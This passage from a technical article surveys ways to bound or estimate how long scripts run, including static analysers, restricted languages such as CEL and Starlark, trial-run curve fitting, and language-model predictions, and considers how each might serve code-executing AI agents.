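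This way of counting is called amortised analysis. Robert Tarjan introduced it in the 1980s with a similar stack example. *A Simple and Scalable Static Analysis for Bound Analysis* (Sinn, Zuleger and Veith, 2014) derives the bound 2m for that example automatically, using an analyser called LOOPUS. LOOPUS checks which other parts of the program can raise the quantity that a loop lowers, how often they run and by how much they raise it. In the loop above, only `append` raises the stack's height, by one each time, and it runs m times. According to Sinn and colleagues, earlier analysers treated "raise by one" as "set to any value up to the maximum", which loses the size of the increase.

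Amortised arguments can also be made partly by hand. Silva, Barbosa and Florido (2022), in *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds*, built a proof system in which a programmer helps tighten the bound and software checks the resulting proof. They observe that tighter bounds often take more effort to prove, which would be a drawback for scripts that run only once.

### Recursive functions

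For a recursive function, an analyser can bound the number of calls. It looks for an expression U that satisfies this condition for every argument x:

U(x) ≥ 1 + the sum of U over the recursive calls that x makes directly

The 1 counts the call itself. If the condition holds and the function finishes, a call with argument x leads to at most U(x) calls in total.

A function can find the largest item in a list by splitting the list in two and calling itself on both parts, until each part has one item. For a list of m items, U(m) = 2m − 1 is an upper bound on the number of calls. If the parts have k and m − k items, the first call plus the bounds for the two parts is 1 + (2k − 1) + (2(m − k) − 1) = 2m − 1. A list of 256 items therefore needs at most 511 calls.

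For the plain Fibonacci function, the condition is U(n) ≥ 1 + U(n − 1) + U(n − 2) when n is at least 2. When n is 0 or 1 there are no recursive calls, so U only has to be at least 1. Suppose U is linear, so that U(n) = an + b. For n = 3, the condition becomes

3a + b ≥ 1 + (2a + b) + (a + b) = 3a + 2b + 1

which means that b ≤ −1. But U(0) = b has to be at least 1. No linear U can satisfy both, so none exists once the inputs include 3. (For inputs up to 2, U(n) = 2n + 1 works.) A tool that looks only for linear expressions will report that it found no bound.

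Other expressions do satisfy the condition, such as the exact number of calls, 2F(n+1) − 1. Dall'Olio also gives a rule based on how deeply the calls nest. Since n falls with every recursive call, the nesting is at most n levels deep, and a function that calls itself up to twice each time it runs makes at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 calls. For n = 60, this bound is about 460,000 times the exact number.

### When an analyser finds no bound

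An analyser can fail to find a bound for a program that is fast. For example, a tool that ignores `@cache` finds no linear U for the Fibonacci function, even when caching makes it run in linear time.

Even a proof that a program finishes may not lead to a bound. *Modular Automatic Complexity Analysis of Recursive Integer Programs* (2025) extends the KoAT tool to recursive programs and reports that the tool could prove termination for 43 more examples than it could bound.

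To show that a program is slow, an analyser needs a lower bound on its worst-case running time. *Inferring Lower Runtime Bounds for Integer Programs* (Frohn, Naaf and colleagues, 2019) presents LoAT, a tool that derives such bounds. An upper bound must cover every possible run, and it stays valid if the analyser also includes runs that could never happen. A lower bound on the worst case needs only one family of inputs, but the runs on those inputs must be possible. LoAT replaces each loop with a summary that never overstates the number of passes. When no loops remain, it searches for ever larger inputs that satisfy the program's conditions and make the running time grow.

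For the plain Fibonacci function, LoAT proves that computing fib(n) takes at least 2^(n/2 − 1) − 1 calls. This bound is exponential because fib(n) makes two calls with arguments of at least n − 2, so the work at least doubles whenever n rises by two. The true count grows faster, but for n = 80 the lower bound is about 550 billion calls, or 15 hours at the reference speed. That would justify rejecting `fib(80)` without running it.

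Frohn and colleagues tested LoAT on 689 small programs that compute with whole numbers, and compared it with four tools that derive upper bounds. These found no upper bound for 265 of the programs. LoAT proved that 213 of the 265 have runs of unlimited length, so no upper bound exists for them. The other 52 remained undecided. LoAT also proved exponential growth for all 13 programs that had an exponential upper bound. It took two seconds per program on average.

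In this collection, then, most programs for which no upper bound was found really had none. That may not hold for agents' scripts, because the collection contains many artificial programs written to test analysers. LoAT also doesn't handle data structures such as lists. To use it on programs with such structures, someone would first have to translate those programs into ones that use only whole numbers, without adding runs that the originals don't have.

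### How many programs get a bound

*Crosscheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) tested a version of CrossCheck that works inside Clang, a C and C++ compiler. One test used 29 kernels from TACLeBench, a collection of small C programs for research on real-time systems. The kernels include filters, sorting routines and matrix calculations, and contain 220 loops with a documented maximum number of passes.

CrossCheck bounded 142 of the 220 loops without hints from a programmer, using the arguments that the programs actually pass to their functions. For 131 of these, the bound equalled the documented maximum. One of the largest overestimates was for binary search, where the bound was 29 passes and the documented maximum is 4. Dall'Olio also ran the programs and counted passes, and no bound was below the observed count.

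All 220 loops have a finite maximum, so the 78 without a derived bound are further cases where failing to find a bound doesn't show how much computation the code will use. A single such loop also leaves the whole program without a bound, and only 10 of the 29 complete programs received one. When Dall'Olio supplied 84 loop limits from the documentation, the number of programs with a bound rose to 23, but two of those limits were one pass too low.

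Most failures came from missing information about values. Without the arguments from the calling program, CrossCheck found no upper bound for 87 loops. In 55 of them, a variable in the loop's condition had no known range when the loop started. In another 27, the condition didn't depend on a whole-number variable that the analyser could track, for example because the counter was a decimal number or the loop compared strings. In the remaining five, the ranges were known but CrossCheck found no ranking function.

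Dall'Olio also compared CrossCheck with KoAT2 (the current version of KoAT), CoFloCo (which translates a program into cost equations and splits loops into phases), and the cost analysis in Infer, an open-source tool from Meta. A second test used 553 C programs from an annual competition for analysers.

| Tool | Functions bounded in the kernels (of 267) | Competition programs bounded (of 553) |
|---|---|---|
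| CrossCheck | 165 | 147 |
| KoAT2 | 142 | 288 |
| CoFloCo | 139 | 264 |
| Infer | 204 | not tested |

CrossCheck does better on the kernels because many of their loops have a fixed number of passes. The competition programs have bounds that depend on their inputs, and some contain nested loops that share a counter or loops that change direction. KoAT2 and CoFloCo, which were designed for such programs, together found bounds for 305 of the 553 (55%). Some of the others have no bound, so this percentage understates how well the two tools do.

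Infer bounded the most functions, but its answers are not always true upper bounds. According to its documentation, the analysis doesn't handle recursion, and it reported a constant bound for the recursive Fibonacci function in the kernels. A code-executing tool that relied on Infer would let `fib(60)` run for days. oRange, an analyser for real-time C programs, made a smaller mistake, reporting at most one pass for a loop that makes two. Coverage figures are therefore hard to compare unless the bounds are sound.

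Speed also matters if a tool has to check every script. CrossCheck took about 4 minutes for the 29 kernels, an average of about 8 seconds each, longer than the 4 to 6 seconds that Zheng and colleagues measured for an agent's typical command. One larger program took more than 6 minutes.

### Checking the analyser's answer

A bug in the software that derives a bound can make the bound wrong. CrossCheck's compiler plugin has about 3,400 lines of C++, which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote under Dall'Olio's direction, and it depends on a large external solver. For many functions, the plugin therefore produces a certificate along with the bound. The certificate contains a copy of the function's program, its invariants, its ranking functions and the numbers needed to show that each requirement follows.

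A much smaller program then checks the certificate using only whole-number arithmetic. Dall'Olio proved that this checker never accepts a false bound for the program in the certificate. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The checker accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 kernel functions with a bound. To test the program surrounding the proven part, Dall'Olio changed one number at a time in valid certificates. The checker rejected 1,983 of the 2,029 altered certificates, and the other 46 still held in every test run.

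The proof doesn't establish that the program in the certificate matches the original C function. Dall'Olio found a bug of this kind. C sets the starting value of a "static" variable only once, but the plugin treated it as being set on every call. The plugin therefore produced a certificate for a loop whose real number of passes could grow from call to call. The checker accepted the certificate because the bound was correct for the program in it.

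CrossCheck can guard against such errors by having a separate, simpler translator describe the source code and then comparing the two descriptions. This worked for 152 of the 161 certificates. Users must still trust the simpler translator, any step counts entered by hand for library functions, and assumptions such as no interference from other threads. Converting the bound from steps into seconds is also hard on processors whose speed depends on what they have recently loaded from memory.

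Certificates could be useful for code-executing tools because it doesn't matter who writes them. In principle, the model that writes a script could also propose its ranking functions and invariants, and the checker would reject a wrong proposal instead of accepting a false bound.

### Functional programs

In functional languages such as OCaml, programs mostly build new data instead of changing variables, which makes their resource use easier to track. A static tool called Resource Aware ML (RaML) derives bounds for such programs, but it fails on some short ones. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) tests another tool, Compas, on ten programs from RaML's benchmark set for which RaML found no bound or ran out of time. Compas produced a formula for all ten, taking between 2 and 144 seconds on each.

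Compas explores every path a program can take on inputs up to a small size. It represents unknown values by symbols, so one exploration covers many concrete inputs. It then fits a formula that is never below any observed step count. In one example, a function multiplies every item of one list by every item of another. Compas explored all lists of up to four items and derived M + M·L steps for lists of lengths M and L, which is exact.

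Compas gave a quadratic bound for one of the ten programs, a Fibonacci function that stores its results. For a program that uses AVL trees, a kind of sorted tree, Compas gave a cubic bound, although an earlier method had found growth of only (M + L) log M.

The guarantee covers only the inputs that Compas explored. The formula is an extrapolation for larger inputs, on which a program may behave quite differently, so it is weaker than KoAT's bounds.

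### What carries over to Python

These results are all for C, for programs that compute with whole numbers, or for small functional programs. The mathematics also applies to Python, and a loop such as `for i in range(n)` has an obvious ranking function. But CrossCheck rejects any function that allocates memory, throws exceptions or chooses at run time which function to call, and ordinary Python does all three. Creating a list allocates memory, a `for` loop ends when its iterator raises an exception, and Python looks up a method each time the program calls it. An analyser for Python would have to handle these features, so it would probably cover a smaller share of typical scripts than CrossCheck does of C.

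Python's dynamic types make it hard to tell how much computation a single operation takes. The expression `a + b` may add two small numbers, join two long lists or run code that a programmer wrote for a new type. Without knowing the types, an analyser has to assume the worst case or report "unknown". Sizes can be unclear even when the types are known. For the loop that doubles a string 40 times, an analyser would need size bounds like KoAT's to work out how long the string becomes, and a rule that counts every character copied.

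Input sizes are a problem in C too. Dall'Olio could bound only 161 of the 786 functions in a signal-processing library when inputs could have any size. When he assumed that every whole-number input was between 1 and 1,024, and specified the resource use of two memory functions, he could bound 616.

A code-executing tool can often measure the input instead of assuming a range, because the user's file is already in the sandbox. Suppose a script runs the pair loop on the rows of a 10 MB file. Each row takes at least one byte, so the file has at most 10 million rows, and the loop needs at most about 58 days. If the rows are actually 100 bytes long, there are 100,000 of them and the loop takes about eight minutes. The tool could avoid this overestimate by deriving a formula in n before the run, counting the rows, and evaluating the formula. This doesn't help with a loop that stops when a result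 is accurate enough, because its number of passes depends on the values in the file.

Much of the computation in a data-analysis script happens in libraries such as NumPy and pandas, whose most intensive parts are compiled code. For those parts, the analyser has only the function's name. When code is missing, CrossCheck accepts a person's statement of how much computation it uses and lists that statement as an assumption. Someone could write such statements for the most common Python functions, but many would need detailed conditions. When pandas joins two tables, for instance, the result has about as many rows as the inputs if every key is unique, but up to the product of their row counts if all rows share one key. If a statement gives too low a figure, every bound that relies on it may be wrong.

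A script may start another program or run code that it has built as text. An analyser can bound that step only if it can work out exactly what will run. If it can't, the script as a whole gets no bound.

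## Restricting the language so that cost can be bounded

A language designer can leave out the features of Python that prevent analysers from bounding a program's computation. In a small enough language, a check can find an upper bound for every program, or at least guarantee that every program ends. The Linux kernel, the cluster manager Kubernetes and the configuration language Starlark all use this approach, but their guarantees differ in strength.

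### Simulating every path

eBPF is a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A runaway program there could freeze the whole machine. Linux has included eBPF since December 2014, and according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a verifier statically checks every program when a user loads it.

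The verifier first checks the program's structure, including whether any instructions are unreachable. It then starts at the first instruction and follows all possible paths, simulating each instruction and tracking what the registers and stack can contain, according to the Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation. Where a branch depends on unknown input, it follows both sides. The verifier rejects a program if it has to simulate more than 1 million instructions, according to the kernel's *bpf design QA*. Programs from users without special privileges can also contain at most 4,096 instructions.

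Before Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop if it can simulate every pass within its instruction limit. In an example from eBPF Docs, a loop with up to 100 passes, 20 instructions per pass and a few branches uses a few thousand instructions of that limit. With 100,000 passes, the same loop would use at least 2 million and be rejected, although it would run in about two milliseconds at a billion instructions per second.

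Branches can also cause false alarms. Twenty `if` statements in a row allow 2²⁰ paths, just over a million. The verifier usually simulates far fewer, because it skips the rest of a path when it reaches a situation it has already checked. But *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that Cilium, a large networking project, regularly has to adjust its code to satisfy the verifier.

In return, a program that the verifier simulates in full executes at most about a million instructions per run, plus the work of any kernel functions it calls. Linux 5.17 weakened this guarantee by adding `bpf_loop`, which can repeat a piece of code up to about 8.4 million times without the verifier simulating every pass. Two nested `bpf_loop` calls can make 70 trillion passes, which would take almost 20 hours at a billion passes per second.

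Simulating every pass is worthwhile in the kernel because a program checked once may run for every incoming network packet. An agent's script often runs only once, so a tool might as well run it under a limit.

### Calculating the worst case from declared sizes

Kubernetes runs programs on clusters of machines. Its users can define new kinds of configuration object and write rules for them in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), for instance that a minimum must not exceed a maximum. The rules run inside the server that handles requests for the whole cluster, so a slow rule could delay everyone.

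CEL has no `while` loops or recursive functions. A rule can repeat work only through operations such as `all`, which applies a test to each item in a list. The length of the list therefore limits the number of passes, so the check doesn't need to search for ranking functions. The estimator in Google's *cost.go* goes through the syntax tree and multiplies the maximum length of each list by the cost of the test.

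It measures cost in abstract units, which Kubernetes describes as independent of the hardware and its load. A simple comparison counts as one unit. The cost of matching a regular expression is roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, because CEL's matching engine doesn't backtrack. The pattern `(a+)+$`, which would take Python hours to run on forty letters, has a cost of at most a few hundred units in CEL.

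One of the examples in the Kubernetes documentation is a rule that two lists must have no item in common:

```
self.set1.all(e, !(e in self.set2))
```

For each item `e` in the first list, `in` counts as one unit per item in the second list. If the author declares that each list contains at most 1,000 whole numbers, the estimate is 1,000 × 1,000, or 1 million units, plus a few for each item. Kubernetes accepts up to 10 million units per rule, so this rule passes.

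If the author declares no maximum list length, Kubernetes uses the longest list that fits in a 3 MiB request. Each whole number takes at least one byte, plus one for the comma after it, so the formula in the Kubernetes source code (2022) gives (3,145,728 − 2) / 2 = 1,572,863 items. Squaring that gives about 2.5 trillion units, almost 250,000 times the limit.

Kubernetes' *config.go* (2023) equates 1 million units with roughly 0.1 seconds, the same rate as the reference speed of 10 million steps per second. At that rate, the estimates are:

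| Declared maximum for each list | Estimated units | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 seconds | accepted |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1 seconds | accepted |
| 3,000 | 9 million | 0.9 seconds | accepted |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10 seconds | refused |
| none | 2.5 trillion | about 2.9 days | refused |

The last estimate is about four times too high, because the two lists have to share the 3 MiB. The worst case would still take about 17 hours, so the refusal is justified for the largest possible lists. Most real lists are short, though, and the author can get the rule accepted by declaring a maximum length. Kubernetes then rejects any object whose list is longer.

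The designers tried to avoid requiring a maximum length for every list. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876* (2021), the design document, reports that going through a list of 1,572,000 items once took 400 milliseconds, which the designers multiplied by five for safety. They decided to allow most rules that go through a list once, and to refuse rules whose running time grows quadratically or faster unless the author declares small enough maximums. For example, a cubic rule is fine for a list of at most three items.

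### False alarms and a second limit

Kubernetes refuses some rules because its estimate multiplies maximums that can't occur together. It accepts the rule `self.all(x, x == 5)` for a list of whole numbers without a declared maximum length, but refuses it when the rule applies to each of several such lists inside another list. The estimate multiplies the largest possible number of inner lists by the largest possible length of each. But all the inner lists must fit into one request, so together they can't contain more numbers than a single list could. The bound on the stack loop had the same flaw when the analyser multiplied passes instead of adding them up over the whole run.

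Mistakes in the estimator cause other false alarms. Red Hat recorded a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text, so it predicted very high costs for them until developers fixed the bug. Refusals were common enough that a conference talk, *Exceeded your validation cost budget* (Speed, 2024), was about relatively simple rules that the server estimates at more than 100 times the allowed cost.

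Kubernetes also counts the units a rule uses while it runs, and stops the rule at 1 million units per call. This is a tenth of the limit on the static estimate, so a rule that passes the static check can still fail when it runs. The comparison of two lists with a declared maximum of 3,000 items each passes the check, but uses about 9 million units when both lists are full and share no items. *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (Google Open Source Blog, 2023) describes such failures as possible but rare.

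The runtime limit already protects the server. According to the design document, the static estimate is mainly there to give useful feedback to the rule's author, who can fix the problem. Without it, an author could publish a rule that worked on small test objects, and someone else would find out months later that the server refused a large but valid object.

### Programs that are certain to end

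Starlark is a language based on Python that Google developed for its build tool Bazel. It has no `while` loop. A `for` loop can only go through a finite collection, which the program may not change during the loop, and by default no function may call itself, directly or through other functions. Every Starlark program therefore ends, provided the functions supplied from outside do too. The interpreter reports recursion only when it happens during a run, so part of the guarantee comes from the interpreter, not from a static check. (Some versions have an option that allows `while` loops and recursion.)

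These rules do prevent some runaway programs. The plain Fibonacci function fails at its first inner call, so the model has to compute the numbers in a loop, which takes linear time. But the pair loop is valid Starlark, and it would still take about 14 hours on a million rows. Nested loops with fixed limits can take much longer. If each loop makes 1,000 passes, the times at the reference speed are:

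| Loops inside one another | Passes of the innermost loop | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1 billion | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 1 trillion | about 28 hours |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | about 3.2 years |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | about 3,170 years |

All of these programs are certain to end, and the last is only seven or eight lines long. Starlark's rules don't include an estimate of how much computation a program will need, so anyone who runs untrusted Starlark code also needs an interpreter that counts steps, or a time limit.

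CEL programs can take just as long. A project page from Google says that CEL "evaluates in linear time", but CEL's language definition, *langdef.md*, shows that nested operations can take exponential time:

```
[0,1].all(x, [0,1].all(x, ... [0,1].all(x, 1/0) ... ))
```

Each level of nesting goes through two items, so k levels evaluate the innermost expression 2ᵏ times. The division by zero keeps `all` from stopping early, because after an error a later item could still make the result false. Forty levels fit into little more than 500 characters but need about 1.1 trillion evaluations, or 31 hours. Kubernetes would reject the rule because its estimator would double the estimate at every level. A program that embeds CEL without an estimate or a limit would not be protected. The language definition suggests limiting how deeply these operations can nest, or disabling them.

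### Which agent tasks would fit

A code-executing tool that used such a language could calculate a cost formula for every script and would rarely return "unknown". Unlike Kubernetes, which estimates the cost of a rule before any data exist, it could put the real sizes from the user's file into the formula. It could then report to the model that a script would take 14 hours on this file, and the model could rewrite the script before running it.

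How much this helps depends on what the agent does:

| Task | Possible language | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Select invoices above $1,000 | CEL | none |
| Query a database | SQL without recursion | joins can produce enormous results |
| Look up 20 customers with a search tool and combine the answers | Starlark | the time each lookup takes |
| Add up sales by month and find unusual ones | Starlark with a few mathematical functions | large files |
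| Fit a statistical model | Python with numerical libraries | repetition until the result is accurate enough |
| Build a project and run its tests | whatever the project uses | the tool can't choose the language |

The first four tasks need only short scripts that loop over known collections. A restricted language would cover little of the work of coding agents, because most of the code they run belongs to the user's project.

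These restrictions can make even a simple task awkward, such as listing all the files in a folder and its subfolders. In Python, an agent would naturally write a function that calls itself for each subfolder. In Starlark, it has to keep a list of folders still to visit and choose a maximum number of passes in advance. A limit of 10,000 will miss some files if there are 12,000 folders, while a limit of a billion will make any estimate based on it far too high. CEL can't express the task at all. The Kubernetes design document excludes similar cases, including data nested to an arbitrary depth and checks that need a network request, which it leaves to separate programs.

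Adding libraries brings back the problem of library functions whose running time is hidden. Under the CEL definition, whoever adds a function is responsible for stating how its running time grows. This is hardest for functions that call other services, because their running time depends on a remote machine.

Models are also trained on far more Python than Starlark or CEL, so they would probably make more mistakes in the smaller languages, at least at first. If a tool let them use ordinary Python whenever a script didn't fit the restricted language, the riskiest programs would tend to be written in Python, where the cost formula doesn't apply.

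Some recent agent systems restrict the language, but mainly for other reasons. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, has a model write its plan in a subset of Python so that an interpreter can track where each piece of data came from and block unsafe uses. Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python meant for model-written code, limits resource use while the code runs. No published agent system seems to calculate the most computation each script could need and reject scripts above a limit, as Kubernetes does for its rules.

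## Estimating cost from trial runs or with a language model

A tool can also estimate the running time of ordinary Python code by timing the script on small inputs and extrapolating, or by prompting a language model for an estimate. Both methods give an answer for many scripts on which a bound analyser would report "unknown". Neither estimate is guaranteed, so the true running time may be far longer.

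### Fitting a curve to short runs

Suppose a script calls the plain recursive Fibonacci function with n = 50. The tool first runs the function with n = 20, 24 and 28, which takes 2.3, 15 and 104 milliseconds. (These timings are invented, but they are close to the reference speed.) The tool then fits two curves to the timings, an exponential T(n) = c · rⁿ and a power curve T(n) = a · nᵇ.

Each curve has two unknown numbers, so the tool can make both curves pass through the first and last timings. Between those two, the running time rose by a factor of 45.2. For the exponential curve, n rose by 8, so r is the eighth root of 45.2, or about 1.61. For the power curve, n rose by a factor of 1.4, so b = ln 45.2 / ln 1.4, or about 11.3. The middle timing shows which curve fits better:

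| n | Measured | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 ms | 2.3 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 24 | 15 ms | 15.5 ms | 18.1 ms |
| 28 | 104 ms | 104 ms | 104 ms |
| 50 | not run | about 62 minutes | about 74 seconds |

The exponential curve misses the middle timing by 3% and the power curve by 21%. The tool therefore uses the exponential curve and predicts 62 minutes, close to the 68 minutes calculated from the exact number of calls. The three trials take about an eighth of a second in total.

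The choice of curve changes the prediction by a factor of 50, and that choice depends on a difference of three milliseconds at n = 24. Even with the right curve, small timing errors become larger errors in the prediction. If a background task had delayed the first run by 0.7 milliseconds, the exponential curve would predict only 30 minutes. Longer trials reduce this problem because a short delay is a smaller share of each timing.

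Trials of increasing size also expose the pair loop, which looks harmless in a single small test. The loop takes 0.05 seconds on the first 1,000 rows of a file, 0.2 seconds on 2,000 rows and 0.8 seconds on 4,000, so each doubling of the rows multiplies the time by four. A million rows is 250 times as many as in the last trial, so the predicted time is 0.8 × 250² = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

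### Measuring growth automatically

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, automated this method to label over a million solutions to programming-contest problems. Their software starts with a Python program and one example input, and works in four steps:

1. It makes larger inputs from the example. If there are several inputs, such as a list and a number, it enlarges each one separately and also enlarges them together.
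2. It runs the program on every input in a separate sandbox and records time and memory.
3. For each candidate growth rate, such as n, n log n or n², it finds the curve closest to the measurements. It then picks the growth rate with the smallest remaining error, with a preference for simpler ones.
4. It repeats this for each way of enlarging the inputs and combines the results into one answer.

Hand labels matched the software's growth rates for time on 84% of a sample of 125 of the programs, and for memory on 82% of another 125. Chambon and colleagues had already removed unstable results from the set that the samples came from, so agreement would probably be lower on arbitrary scripts.

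Some disagreements may be harmless. When the input grows from 1,000 to 2,000 items, linear time doubles and n log n time rises by a factor of 2.2, a difference that noise can easily hide. Confusing the two would rarely make a runaway program look safe to run. The human labels also describe the algorithm in theory, while the software measures what Python does. A loop that builds a string with `s += x` takes quadratic time in theory but usually close to linear time in CPython, so a tool that is about to run it there needs the measured result.

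When Chambon and colleagues repeated the measurements 20 times, 91.9% of the results for time were consistent. For 4.5% of the problems, the software failed on more than 90% of the solutions. To enlarge an input, the software first needs code that splits the input text into separate variables. Language models wrote this code correctly for 82% of the problems in the original collection. Contest problems describe their input format exactly, but users' files often come without such a description, so this step might fail more often in a code-executing tool.

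### Searching for slow inputs

Larger inputs don't always trigger a program's worst case. For example, a function that strips leading angle brackets from a name is fast on long names without brackets. ShadowProbe, the tool that Xie and colleagues built to find hidden resource use in libraries, therefore has a language model design the inputs.

ShadowProbe first screens the source for loops, recursion and suspicious library calls. For each function it selects, it collects the other definitions the function needs to run. The model then writes several input generators, small programs that produce an input of any requested size. Each is based on a different guess about what might slow the function down, and ShadowProbe keeps the one with the strongest measured growth.

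The timing stage finds the smallest and largest practical input sizes, then adds sizes between them at equal ratios (for example, 1,000 between 100 and 10,000). It runs each size three times to reduce noise, discards runs that exceed a time limit, and fits a curve. It then assigns one of four labels: low-order (at most n log n), polynomial, exponential or unknown.

ShadowProbe correctly labelled all ten small Java programs in the WISE set. An older tool, SPF-WCA, got nine right but labelled an exponential-time travelling-salesman program as polynomial. SPF-WCA analyses a program's worst-case paths symbolically, and it could not get beyond seven cities within 72 hours, whereas ShadowProbe ran the program on up to 22 cities.

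The results on large projects are more informative, since nobody had listed their faults in advance. ShadowProbe found 162 new faults in five projects. Maintainers have confirmed 84 of them and fixed 41 of those 84. They had not yet decided on the other 78, which may also be real.

Xie and colleagues also measured ShadowProbe's accuracy on functions that its screening had selected in Python's email package. With several attempts at finding a slow input for each function, it detected 71.0% of the 69 slow functions, and 64.5% of its alarms were right. The detection rate fell to 53.6% when the model could write only one input generator per function, and to 52.2% without the surrounding definitions.

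ShadowProbe took an average of 379 seconds per program on WISE, far longer than an agent's typical command, so it is too slow to run on every script. It could be more useful for libraries, because many scripts call the same functions and could share one measurement. Bound analysers need someone to state how much computation each library function uses, and these measurements could at least show when a stated amount is too low.

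### Where trial runs mislead

A fast-growing part of a program can stay hidden behind a slower-growing part in small trials. Suppose a script spends a millisecond reading each row and then runs the pair loop:

| Rows | Reading | Pair loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.05 seconds | 1.05 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 4,000 | 4 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
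| 1,000,000 | about 17 minutes | about 14 hours | about 14 hours |

In the trials, each doubling of the number of rows multiplies the total time by about 2.1 or 2.2, which looks like n log n growth. A power curve through the last two trials predicts 40 minutes for a million rows, about one twentieth of the true time. The pair loop doesn't take longer than reading the rows until there are about 20,000 of them. A curve with separate linear and quadratic terms would fit these exact figures, but real timings are noisy, and a few per cent of noise could make the quadratic term undetectable.

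The change can also be sudden, because a library may switch to a different method above a certain size, or the program may run out of memory. A script that stores all pairs from two lists of 4,000 names needs 128 MB for its pointers alone and finishes normally, so a trial at that size would show no slowdown. With 100,000 names in each list, the same script fills a 5 GiB container and crashes.

Trials on part of a file can miss the rows that make the code slow. The pattern `(\w+\s?)+$` matches ordinary lines quickly but can run for hours on a 40-character identifier followed by an exclamation mark. If that identifier is in row 800,000, a trial on the first 4,000 rows will miss it. Sampling rows at random doesn't help much if only one row is harmful. An attacker can also put the harmful row outside the part being tested.

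Some scripts can't safely run more than once. Three trials of a script that emails overdue customers would send three rounds of reminders before the real run. The tool could run the trials on a copy of the files with the network switched off, but a script that needs the network would then fail, and its timing couldn't be used to estimate how long the real run would take.

Other scripts have no obvious size to vary. The loop that doubles a string 40 times reads no file, and its only size is the number 40 in the source. A tool could replace that number with 10 and 20, but in a longer script it would have to work out which of many numbers to change. Input files can also be hard to shorten. A table is still valid if it's cut after 1,000 rows, but a script usually can't open a compressed archive that has been cut in half.

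The trials may also never finish. If the script calls `fib(60)` directly, shortening the user's file doesn't change that call, and the first trial takes days. Every trial therefore needs its own time limit, as in ShadowProbe, so a tool that estimates running time this way still depends on a limit enforced during the run.

### Asking a model for the growth rate

A language model can read a script without running it, so side effects and missing inputs aren't a problem. Chambon and colleagues tested 14 models on 640 contest solutions, whose growth rates they had measured with their own software. The best model at predicting how running time grows, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was right in 64.2% of cases. Always answering "linear" would have scored 39.5%.

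Many contest problems have several solutions with different growth rates, such as a slow one with nested loops and a fast one with a dictionary. Under a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a problem only if it labels a solution of every growth rate correctly. This penalises a model that recognises the problem and always names the best-known solution's growth rate. The highest score for running time was 41.4%, and always answering "linear" scores zero. The highest score for memory was 15.1%.

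These models, which include GPT-4o and o1-mini, are now old. *CWM* (2025) presents a later Meta model that ranked second on the benchmark's public leaderboard by the strict measure for time but did worse on memory. The labels also limit how high a model can score. If they are wrong for about 16% of programs, a model that always gave the correct answer would be marked wrong on those.

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Python programs with seven possible labels, from constant to exponential-type growth. On single programs, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 68.8% of the time and Kimi-K3 63.8%. The programs, labels and scoring differ from those in BigO(Bench), so these figures don't show how much models have improved. Each test had only 80 programs, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

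Fang and colleagues also joined programs into chains, where each program's output became the next one's input. With ten programs in a chain, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 35.0% and Kimi-K3's to 38.8%. To label a chain, a model has to track how large the data become as well as how fast each part runs. If the first part turns n rows into all n² pairs, sorting them takes n² log n time instead of n log n. One mistake about the size of an output makes the input size wrong for every later part. The test included only chains whose overall growth rate differed from that of their slowest part alone, so it was harder than a random selection would have been. But data-analysis scripts often have this structure, such as when they join two tables and sort the result.

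Models may do even worse when the slow part is inside a library. In one test on Python's email package, Xie and colleagues switched off ShadowProbe's timing stage and had the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge each function's growth rate from the code. It detected 7.2% of the slow functions, compared with 71.0% with timing. It also wrongly flagged fewer of the other functions, 3.3% instead of 12.7%, so it had judged most functions to be fast.

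### Asking whether a program ends

Models have done much better on termination. Sultan and colleagues asked five of them whether each of the 2,328 C programs from the SV-COMP competition always stops. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that always stop. It scored 0.97 on programs that can run forever when judged on single answers, and 0.96 when they accepted only verdicts on which ten answers agreed. With single answers, GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 0.73 on programs that always stop and 0.49 on programs that can run forever.

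GPT-5 with ten answers would have come second among the tools entered in 2025 under the competition's scoring, which penalises wrong answers heavily. Most of its errors were in programs with several threads, and it was almost always right about ordinary loops and recursion. All the models scored lower as programs got longer. Changing the names of functions and variables made no difference, which suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised the programs.

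The models had much more trouble proving their verdicts. When a model reported that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the program, which separate software then checked. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts came with a path that passed. None of its failures were formatting errors, so the descriptions were wrong. A tool that required a checked proof would therefore discard more than half of GPT-5's correct warnings.

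Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler explanation, in which the model states which inputs make the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time on 40 short programs with simple conditions, and 76.7% of the time on 40 programs whose conditions involved products or squares. A code-executing tool could use such an answer, because it often has the actual input and can check whether that input meets the condition.

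The F1 scores are high partly because endless programs make up 34.4% of the competition's tasks. An F1 score of 0.97 could mean 97% precision and 97% recall, in which case the model would wrongly flag about 1.6% of the programs that stop. If only 100 of 100,000 scripts were endless and the error rates stayed the same, the model would catch 97 of them and raise about 1,600 false alarms, roughly 16 for each endless script caught.

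Even a perfect termination checker would miss most of the runaway programs described so far, because programs such as `fib(60)` and the pair loop eventually stop.

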